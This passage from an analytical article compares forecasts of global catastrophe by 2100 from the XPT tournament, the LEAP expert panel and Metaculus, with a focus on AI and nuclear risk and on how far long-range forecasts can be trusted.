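The two groups were much closer on nuclear weapons, at 4% and 8%. Forecasters had a record going back to 1945 but disagreed on how to interpret it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the most common base rate was zero, since the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some excluded those too, because they happened during a world war.

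Some forecasters used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have never happened. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the rule gives 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 3 in 77, or 3.9%. But at 3.9% a year, a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely, so the historical record is compatible with almost any forecast, including both 4% and 8%.

Forecasters who gave higher probabilities put more weight on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. A few tried counting the near misses and estimating the chance that each would have ended in war. This method requires guessing how dangerous a typical near miss was, and the count may leave out incidents that are still secret. Participants also disagreed about whether Russia's war in Ukraine had made the period unusually dangerous or was just on everyone's mind.

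Nuclear winter was the bigger difficulty. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. No one has been able to test models of nuclear winter. One team noted that most of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced the models or resulted from them.

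The Forecasting Research Institute thinks superforecasters and nuclear experts may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. The forecasts support this, since the groups differed more on questions that depended more on how nuclear weapons would affect the climate and food supply. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and nuclear experts gave 4.5%, though only four of the experts answered. The experts' forecast was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe and more than seven times theirs for extinction.

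### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the groups after months of argument, which the organizers had hoped would bring them together. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most still didn't want to change their forecasts.

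Several participants blame the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He thought the tournament spread its discussion too thinly over 59 questions instead of focusing on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might overtake humans. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of the superforecasters he talked to saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he never found a way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI would understand cause and effect until McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

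Other participants complained in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. This participant had a dozen teammates, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another remembered changing opinions in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls.

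A commenter on the same page says that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including arguments about the end of the world. Together with the 42% who had been to effective altruism meetups, this possible bias is a good reason not to treat the 12% for AI as the opinion of AI researchers in general. It is less useful for explaining why nobody changed their mind, since open-minded people should be easier to persuade.

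Alexander considered most of these explanations and concluded that the disagreement was real. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above the estimates of both the superforecasters and the experts. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and remarked that the two groups had themselves refused to defer to each other.

Karger has better evidence against blaming the format, from a follow-up project on AI with 22 people. The project was partly meant to test whether more time would help, and participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but they still hardly converged. The worried group initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. The project also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the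 groups closer together, but even the best of these was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

He suspects that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. In the XPT, participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, as one would expect if a general outlook lay behind all three. But for extinction from causes outside human control, where there are millions of years of evidence about asteroids, experts and superforecasters gave almost identical forecasts of about 0.004%. Outlook seems to matter most where there is little data. Results on shorter-term questions haven't settled which outlook is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

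Part of the dispute over AI was also about timing. In Karger's follow-up, the worried group put the chance of a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, at 40% over the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics put it at 30%. The XPT's own forecasts show a milder version of this pattern. AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times as likely as superforecasters did, but the ratio fell to about seven for 2050 and less than six for 2100.

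## Comparing Metaculus with the 2026 expert panel on AI

The XPT ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are a poor match for recent Metaculus readings. The ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is much closer in time. The latest Metaculus readings are 35% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 25% for the chance that AI would be the cause of one, which together imply about a 9% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. LEAP's median expert put that chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The two sources are therefore compatible on AI, but they differ widely on all other causes combined.

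### The panel and its scenarios

LEAP is a three-year project that surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The experts are computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which gives an idea of the usual turnout, had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The AI question on Metaculus has more forecasters than LEAP has experts, but they joined over nearly eight years, whereas panelists answer each wave within a few weeks.

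The institute also surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who is answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026. Over those nine months, the experts among them raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. AI's share on Metaculus fell from 28% to 25% in roughly the same period. A bigger impact need not mean more danger, but the Metaculus decline seems unlikely to have been part of a wider loss of belief in AI's importance.

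In the ninth wave, panelists forecast AI catastrophes separately for different rates of progress up to 2030. The slow scenario has AI as "merely a capable assistant to human workers", while in the rapid one it can "match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, give fuller descriptions of the scenarios from a related survey, which also had a moderate one:

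| Ability by 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person one day | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
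| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Does the dishes as fast as a person | Helps in any home or factory |

These scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. In that survey, an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human, and respondents could assume that regulation or practical problems would delay its use. A forecast for the rapid scenario can therefore include worlds where very capable AI exists but governments keep it away from anything dangerous.

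### The experts' forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median expert forecasts for a catastrophe related to AI:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. In the rapid scenario, the risk averages about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.1 after that. The risk drops similarly in the slow scenario. So the experts seem to think the most dangerous period comes fairly early, and that a world that gets through it becomes safer.

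In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists thought faster AI progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protective rules.

The panel's forecasts about regulation give that view some support. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was the kind of intervention the optimists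 had in mind.

The institute's summary gives catastrophe figures only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still see far less danger from AI than experts do, as they did in the XPT.

### Where Metaculus and the panel differ

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk in each expert's forecasts. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Calculating each expert's share before taking the median avoids the problem with multiplying two medians on Metaculus.

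A rough total for the slow scenario follows from these figures. If 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%. Subtracting AI from each total gives the chance of a catastrophe that has nothing to do with AI:

| Forecast for 2100 | AI | Any cause | Any cause except AI | AI's part of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 2% | About 6.7% | About 4.7% | 30% |
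| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 10% | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| Metaculus | 8.8% | 35% | 26.3% | 25% |

The two groups differ most on catastrophes not caused by AI, which Metaculus forecasters consider more than five times as likely as the experts do. In late 2025, Metaculus's implied probabilities of a catastrophe from nuclear war (7.7%) and from engineered organisms (8.0%) were each higher than the experts' figure for all non-AI causes combined.

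This also explains why AI's share looks so small on Metaculus. If its forecasters kept their figure for AI but agreed with the experts about everything else, their total would drop from 35% to about 14%, and AI's share would rise from 25% to 64%. Their estimate for AI is close to the experts' figure for rapid progress, but the shares alone, 25% and 67%, could make them seem much less worried about AI than the experts.

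The gap is probably larger than it looks, because the Metaculus threshold is harder to reach than LEAP's. If the two groups held the same views, Metaculus's forecasts should be lower. The XPT is also closer to LEAP here, since its superforecasters' forecasts leave about 7% for causes other than AI.

A newer set of forecasts falls between the panel's and Metaculus's. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. In October 2026, these systems gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a tenth of humanity by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. Both figures are compatible with the LEAP experts' forecasts.

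But the AI systems put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, which leaves at least 3.5% for causes other than AI. The experts give those causes only about 5% through 2100. If the total annual risk stayed constant, 8.5% by 2050 would become about 24% by 2100, about midway between the experts' 15% and the 35% on Metaculus. That assumption may be wrong, since the experts expect the risk from AI to decline after 2050.

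### Combining the slow and rapid scenarios

A Metaculus forecast covers every possible rate of AI progress, while each LEAP forecast assumes one. A fair comparison needs an average of the two scenarios, weighted by how likely each is. If q is the chance of rapid progress, and slow progress is the only alternative, then:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

For example, a 25% chance of rapid progress gives 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%. The same rule gives the table's figures for the other dates and for the total.

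| Chance of rapid progress | AI by 2030 | AI by 2050 | AI by 2100 | Any cause by 2100 | AI's part of the total by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 7.5% | 37% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 2% | 4% | 8.8% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 10.8% | 55% |
| 75% | 0.8% | 4% | 8% | 12.9% | 62% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 65% |

At even odds of rapid progress, AI's share of the total is 55%, which is above 48.5%, the midpoint between 30% and 67%. A catastrophe is more likely with rapid progress, so that scenario accounts for more than half of the total risk and moves AI's share closer to 67%.

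The mixture for AI by 2100 would match the 8.8% on Metaculus only if rapid progress were about 84% likely, and few experts seem to think it is. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 if it happened before 2100. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence in that wave as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The rapid scenario is at least roughly as demanding, includes physical work and has to arrive by 2030, so a consistent expert should give it less than 20%. The mixture would then be below 3.6%, less than half the Metaculus figure.

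Economists surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues gave similar odds. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, they gave the rapid scenario 14% on average and the moderate one 47%, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

All these odds may be too low. In the eighth wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before that survey closed, METR, which measures AI abilities, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress on software tasks was evidently faster than many panelists had expected, although the rapid scenario also requires advances in robotics.

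#### What the mixture leaves out

The formula has no place for moderate progress, which the economists considered the most likely outcome. With their odds, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is:

39% × 2% + 47% × m + 14% × 10%

where m is the chance with moderate progress. If moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, the result is 3.1%. If it is as dangerous as rapid progress, the result is 6.9%. Both are below the Metaculus figure, but the range is wide, so how dangerous moderate progress would be matters more here than the exact odds of rapid progress.

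The mixture also combines medians from the whole panel, but panelists who expect rapid progress may consider it more or less dangerous than the others do. Averaging the panelists' individual mixtures could therefore give quite different figures from those in the table.

LEAP's first wave doesn't supply the missing probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives 23% for the rapid scenario, but the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world. The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that everyone will recognize it if it comes, would expect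 the vote to be close to either 0% or 100%. The institute corrected its description after readers pointed out the error.

The fivefold increase in risk between slow and rapid progress doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in conditional forecasts. People usually want to know what an event would cause, but the forecast covers everything that tends to come with it. For example, progress might be slow because a war had cut off the supply of computer chips. That world would be more dangerous for other reasons, and speeding up AI research would not remove them. The mixture doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the chance of a catastrophe in each scenario, whatever the reason.

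### Whether a catastrophe could be free of AI

The LEAP panelists disagreed about whether AI would play a part in every future catastrophe. The institute's wording allowed both views, because its report uses the phrases "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI" for the same catastrophe. "AI-related" could include a nuclear war or a pandemic if AI played any part in it.

The chance of a catastrophe without AI is about 5% with rapid progress and 4.7% with slow progress. If many panelists had used the broad meaning, that chance should have been lower with rapid progress, because a lot of nuclear and biological risk would have moved into the AI column. Very capable AI might also make some other dangers smaller. In the tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 500,000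 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The typical expert probably didn't count many other disasters as AI catastrophes, though it's possible that rapid progress made some of the other dangers worse and the effects canceled out.

A broader meaning of "AI-related" can't explain the gap with Metaculus either, because relabeling causes doesn't change the total. If Metaculus forecasters adopted the broad meaning and raised AI's share to 67%, their total would still be 35%. AI's implied probability would rise to about 23%, more than twice the experts' highest figure, and the remaining 12% for other causes would still be more than twice the experts' 5%.

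### Surveys with lower thresholds

Some recent surveys report much higher probabilities because they cover much smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on nuclear risk used a threshold of 10 million deaths, about 0.12% of the world's population. A 2026 study from MIT and the University of Queensland defined an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have such an outcome, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The highest figure was 21.5% within five years, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The researchers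 warn against adding up the 24 figures because the risks overlap.

In LEAP's ninth wave, forecasts depended heavily on the threshold for harm. Panelists also forecast whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The experts' forecast for a catastrophe by the same date was between 1% and 5%. Panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

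## Deciding how much weight the forecasts deserve

Metaculus forecasters and the LEAP experts give broadly similar chances of an AI catastrophe, but both groups could be wrong in the same way. Nobody can check either forecast against the outcome until 2100 unless a catastrophe happens first, so trust in them must rest on indirect evidence.

### Whether forecasters have a reason to go low

Some Metaculus users have pointed out that the winning strategy on a question about human extinction is to predict survival. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0.1% chance gains points if humanity survives and won't be alive to lose points if it doesn't. The user who explained this called it a pseudo-humorous comment, but one very active forecaster suspects that several people on the site enter low numbers for this reason.

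A commenter under Besiroglu's forum post replied that hardly anyone could benefit from the trick, because the points arrive in 2100. The commenter guessed that there was a 6% chance that Metaculus would still exist then, a 1% chance that a given user would be alive, and a 15% chance that this user would still care. Multiplying the three gives roughly one in 10,000. Someone else thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher, but even if it were ten times higher, the result would be only about one in 1,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh a reward that unlikely.

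This is a good answer to the charge of gaming, but it also implies that forecasters have little incentive to be accurate. If points in 2100 are worth nothing to people today, they give no one a reason to spend an evening reading about nuclear winter before forecasting.

The trick also works less well on the Ragnarök questions than on extinction. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity leaves most people alive, and perhaps Metaculus too, so a forecaster who said 0.1% could end up with a terrible score. Suppose a user cares only about points and believes the chance of a catastrophe is p. If s is the chance that scoring still takes place after a catastrophe, and scoring is certain without one, the forecast with the best expected score is:

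p × s ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

For a user who believes the probability is 35%, the best forecast is 33% if scoring has a 90% chance of surviving the catastrophe, and 21% if it has a 50% chance. The best forecast drops to zero only if scoring is certain to end, as it is with extinction.

The same reasoning would slightly lower the share of catastrophes attributed to AI. In late 2025 the community prediction put that share at 28%. Forecasters thought that about 30% of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, compared with roughly 10% of the others. If Metaculus scores the cause questions only after a catastrophe, and near extinction ends all scoring, a forecaster with those beliefs who wanted to maximize points would enter 23% for AI instead of 28%.

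Many users don't seem to be lowering their forecasts to earn points, since the median of 35% on the overall question is high compared with the forecasts of every other group that has answered a similar one. The incentive is a bigger worry for questions with early deadlines, such as whether a catastrophe will happen by 2030, because users can expect to be around to collect the points.

One forum commenter describes a way to reward forecasters sooner. Forecasters would predict what probability people will give to a nuclear war by 2100 when asked five years from now, and the organizers could score the predictions then. Repeating this every five years would replace one very long question with a series of short ones. Like reciprocal scoring, this method rewards people for predicting opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

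### How little the outcome will reveal

Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. People who forecast a catastrophe by 2100 get almost no feedback of this kind, and they learn very little even from a decade without a catastrophe.

If the risk is constant, a 35% chance by 2100 is about 0.6% a year, and the 9% that the XPT's superforecasters gave is about 0.13% a year. The chance that the next ten years pass without a catastrophe is 94% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower, so ten years without one would favor the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

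The final result won't settle which forecast was better either. A century without a catastrophe would favor the 9% forecast over the 35% forecast by 1.4 to 1, since they gave that outcome probabilities of 91% and 65%. A catastrophe would favor the higher forecast by about 3.9 to 1. To find out which forecasters are better, someone would have to score them on many comparable questions.

Converting to an annual rate is also a useful check on one's own forecast, because people are poor at judging how risk accumulates over time. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which comes to 63.4% over 100 years if the years are independent. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who in effect average them stay at 1%. A Metaculus user who enters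 35% but finds 0.6% a year far too high should enter a lower number.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Since the Ragnarök forecasts have no results, the closest substitute is the record of other forecasts that looked many years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined this record for a grantmaking foundation and found little to learn from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, and most forecasters never said how confident they were. Often nobody had planned to score the forecasts.

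The Ragnarök questions avoid several of these faults because they have numerical forecasts, a fairly clear threshold and a resolution date. They don't solve the problem of motivation, and they have no natural baseline because no similar event has happened in modern times.

Muehlhauser also notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research program that identified the superforecasters, looked only one to six months ahead. A superforecaster's reputation is therefore mostly evidence of skill at forecasting up to six months ahead.

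#### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best direct test of longer forecasts came later, when Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants had predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, which borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since both change slowly and have known warning signs.

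Specialists did well on questions about nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. At 10 and 25 years, they clearly outperformed a method that used only the actual frequency of such events. They had no advantage on questions about borders (0.097 against 0.092), where errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. So forecasting 25 years ahead is possible on some subjects, and expertise helps on some of those.

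This result is hard to extend to the Ragnarök questions for three reasons. The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The events were also much more common than global catastrophes. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear forecasts and 9 of the 40 border forecasts came true. Finally, participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they rounded small risks down to zero or up to 10%, and zeros made up 65% of all the answers. That scale can't distinguish a forecaster who thinks a risk is 0.1% from one who thinks it is 4%, and most disagreement among forecasters about catastrophes is in that range.

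The researchers also checked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and vanished if there had been a nuclear war. A good score over 25 quiet years isn't strong evidence of skill at judging rare events, because a single such event can reverse the conclusion about who forecasts well. The 1997 participants also forecast whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 100 years. That question is much closer to the Ragnarök questions, but the researchers have to wait until 2097 for the result.

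#### What Metaculus data show

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an analysis by the blogger niplav, gives mixed results on whether Metaculus is less accurate for more distant events, although critics of the Ragnarök forecasts sometimes cite it as evidence that Metaculus is. It compares the accuracy of about 48,000 readings of the Metaculus community prediction and about 44,000 individual forecasts from another site, PredictionBook, in different ways.

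On any one question, forecasts made close to the outcome were generally better than early ones, as one would expect with more information. But forecasts weren't clearly worse on questions that took longer to resolve. On Metaculus, the correlation between how long a question took to resolve and the error of its forecasts was effectively zero (−0.01). This is probably because long-running questions tend to be of a different kind, often about dramatic events that don't happen, which forecasters can easily get right by saying "probably not".

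niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead a forecast becomes no better than a guess. Depending on the method, the answer ranged from under a day to far longer than the age of the universe, so the data can't answer the question. None of the forecasts looked more than ten years ahead in any case.

The research organization Rethink Priorities used forecasts from the same two sites and found that events happened less often than forecasters expected, with a wider gap for forecasts made further ahead. One explanation is that people are reluctant to enter a very low probability for a distant event when they have heard a plausible story about how it could happen.

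If the Ragnarök forecasters have the same habit, 35% is too high, but nobody knows by how much. For PredictionBook forecasts of more than five years, Rethink Priorities fitted a correction that multiplies the forecast by 0.86 and subtracts 11 percentage points. This would turn 35% into 19%, but it would also turn the implied 9% for an AI catastrophe into a negative probability, which is impossible. Rethink Priorities presents the formula only as a rough guide to the direction of the error, and it can't offer more than that for these forecasts.

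The community prediction has a weaker record on AI than on most subjects. One forum commenter calculated that the community prediction's average Brier score a year before the outcome was 0.145 on all questions and 0.254 on AI questions, which is no better than always answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same AI questions, so weighting forecasters by their records seems to have helped a lot. But there were only 13 AI questions, so a few surprising results could account for much of the difference.

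### Who chooses to answer

Only 33 people forecast on the question about other risks, so its result is barely a crowd forecast. Metaculus's weighting gives the newest six or seven forecasters about half the weight. The 20.6% share for other risks, which is almost as large as nuclear war's, could therefore depend on half a dozen people.

Metaculus also showed the same figure in December 2024 and late in 2025. The follow-up forecast on whether such a catastrophe would kill 95% of people was 23.9% both in August 2025 and at the end of October. These figures stayed constant to a tenth of a percentage point because almost nobody was forecasting, not because the risks had stayed the same.

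On the larger questions, self-selection by worried users is the bigger problem. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of Metaculus users are worried and would forecast 60%, and the rest would forecast 10%. The average for all users is 20%. If the worried users are four times as likely to answer, they supply half of the forecasts, and the average rises to 35%.

More forecasters would not fix this bias if they also chose for themselves whether to answer. A thousand self-selected people can be less representative than fifty chosen at random. The size of the bias is unknown, because Metaculus doesn't publish what users who skipped a question would have said. The bias probably raises the overall forecast more than it changes the ranking of the causes, unless most of the worried users are worried about the same cause, which may well be AI.

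The people who do answer also disagree more than they used to. The middle half of forecasts on Tamay Besiroglu's overall question ran from 14% to 52% early in 2025 and from 10% to 60% that August. Some forecasters don't seem to hold their views firmly. One active user thinks a single comment on the site arguably moved the community's estimate on an existential risk question by about 10%.

### Whether the extinction forecasts contradict each other

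Michael Dickens, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted a forecast of existential risk that he could adopt as he does election forecasts. He decided against Metaculus partly because its forecasts seemed inconsistent. When he wrote, the site gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the community predictions in the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%.

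A commenter replied that extinction and a 95% fall are different events. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people, who could rebuild. By then the forecasts were 0.5% for extinction and, on the commenter's calculation, 3.5% for a 95% fall. These are consistent if a fall of that size has a 14% chance of ending in extinction, which someone could reasonably believe.

A Metaculus question tests this reply. *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (Metaculus, 2021) covers a fall to under 400 million people by 2100, and its 44 forecasters gave a median of 29%. Another figure for the same question, listed beside *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (Metaculus, 2020), is 22%. If the chance of a 95% fall is 12.16%, these figures imply a 2.7% to 3.5% chance of extinction, about ten times the 0.3% that Dickens quoted. He was right that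 those forecasts were inconsistent, even though the questions cover different things.

The contradiction has since mostly disappeared. The extinction forecast on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) has risen to 1%, and the Ragnarök figures for near extinction have come down. There are two ways to calculate near extinction from the forecasts of late 2025:

| Method | Chance of a 95% fall by 2100 | Implied chance of extinction |
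| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the overall 35% by a single follow-up forecast of 10% | 3.5% | 0.8–1.0% |
| Calculate each cause separately and add the results | 6.1% | 1.3–1.8% |

The last column shows the results of multiplying by 22% and 29%. Both are close to the 1% on the extinction question, considering how different the groups of forecasters are. About 1,800 people have forecast on extinction, but only 43 on the single follow-up question in the first row.

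The two methods still disagree, since 6.1% is nearly twice 3.5%. Part of the gap exists because the shares add up to more than 100%, but scaling them down would only reduce the 6.1% to about 5.3%. Most of the remaining gap comes from AI and other risks, where forecasters on the separate questions expect near extinction much more often than 10% of the time.

Some forecasts from smaller groups are harder to reconcile. If the population drops below 100 million, 56 forecasters expect it to take 1,300 years to get back above one billion, a tenfold increase. Yet 28 forecasters give a 75% chance that a population below 400 million would reach five billion by the year 3000, which is at least a twelvefold increase in about 900 years. Both could be true if the deeper collapse does lasting damage, but the two groups more likely imagined different scenarios.

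Contradictions like these are evidence that people haven't compared their answers across questions, but they don't show which answer is wrong. Since Dickens wrote, the extinction forecast has tripled from a low level and the near-extinction forecast has halved, so both may have been partly wrong.

### What the XPT's first results show

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people forecast both short-term events and catastrophes by 2100, which allows a test that isn't possible with Metaculus. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares the results with the participants' predictions.

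Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
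| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every line, though they too thought most of these results unlikely. Each result alone favors their view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four were independent, together they would favor it by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so the true weight of the evidence is somewhere between those figures.

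On climate technology, the groups made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

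The institute then checked whether participants with better short-range accuracy held particular views about long-term risk to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

This result doesn't support the claim that the best forecasters rightly dismiss worries about AI, or the claim that worried people are better forecasters. But it is only weak evidence that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range questions, because the test would have had trouble detecting a link even if one existed. Participants differed little in measured skill, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Many of the questions were also easy, since they concerned rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual participants failed to beat a formula that predicted no change.

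Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the experts did, and the AI results so far suggest that they expected it too late, so they should probably raise their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 somewhat. The results don't directly bear on the larger disagreement, which is about whether very capable AI would kill large numbers of people. That depends partly on whether governments would keep such AI under control, which can't be inferred from a model's gold medal in mathematics.

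This limits what better short-term forecasting can achieve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, since nobody can build a track record on artificial general intelligence itself. It also describes extending such records to long-range questions as an open problem. More tournaments would usefully show who understands the pace of AI, but someone could predict benchmark scores very well and still be wrong about catastrophes.

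The median of the XPT participants' answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which does favor the way Metaculus combines forecasts. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, so the Ragnarök medians are probably better than a random Metaculus user's forecast, but they can still contain an error that most users share.

### Which uses the numbers can bear

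The forecasts are most useful for ranking causes coarsely, because an inflated overall forecast doesn't change the order. AI, engineered organisms and nuclear war clearly rank above nanotechnology. The order within the top three means much less, because AI's latest share is only about two percentage points above that of engineered organisms, and the XPT's superforecasters put nuclear war first. Thirty-three forecasts are too few to rank other risks with any confidence.

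The ranking is firmer for the very worst outcomes. Metaculus forecasters and both groups in the XPT thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone or nearly everyone, although they disagreed about almost everything else.

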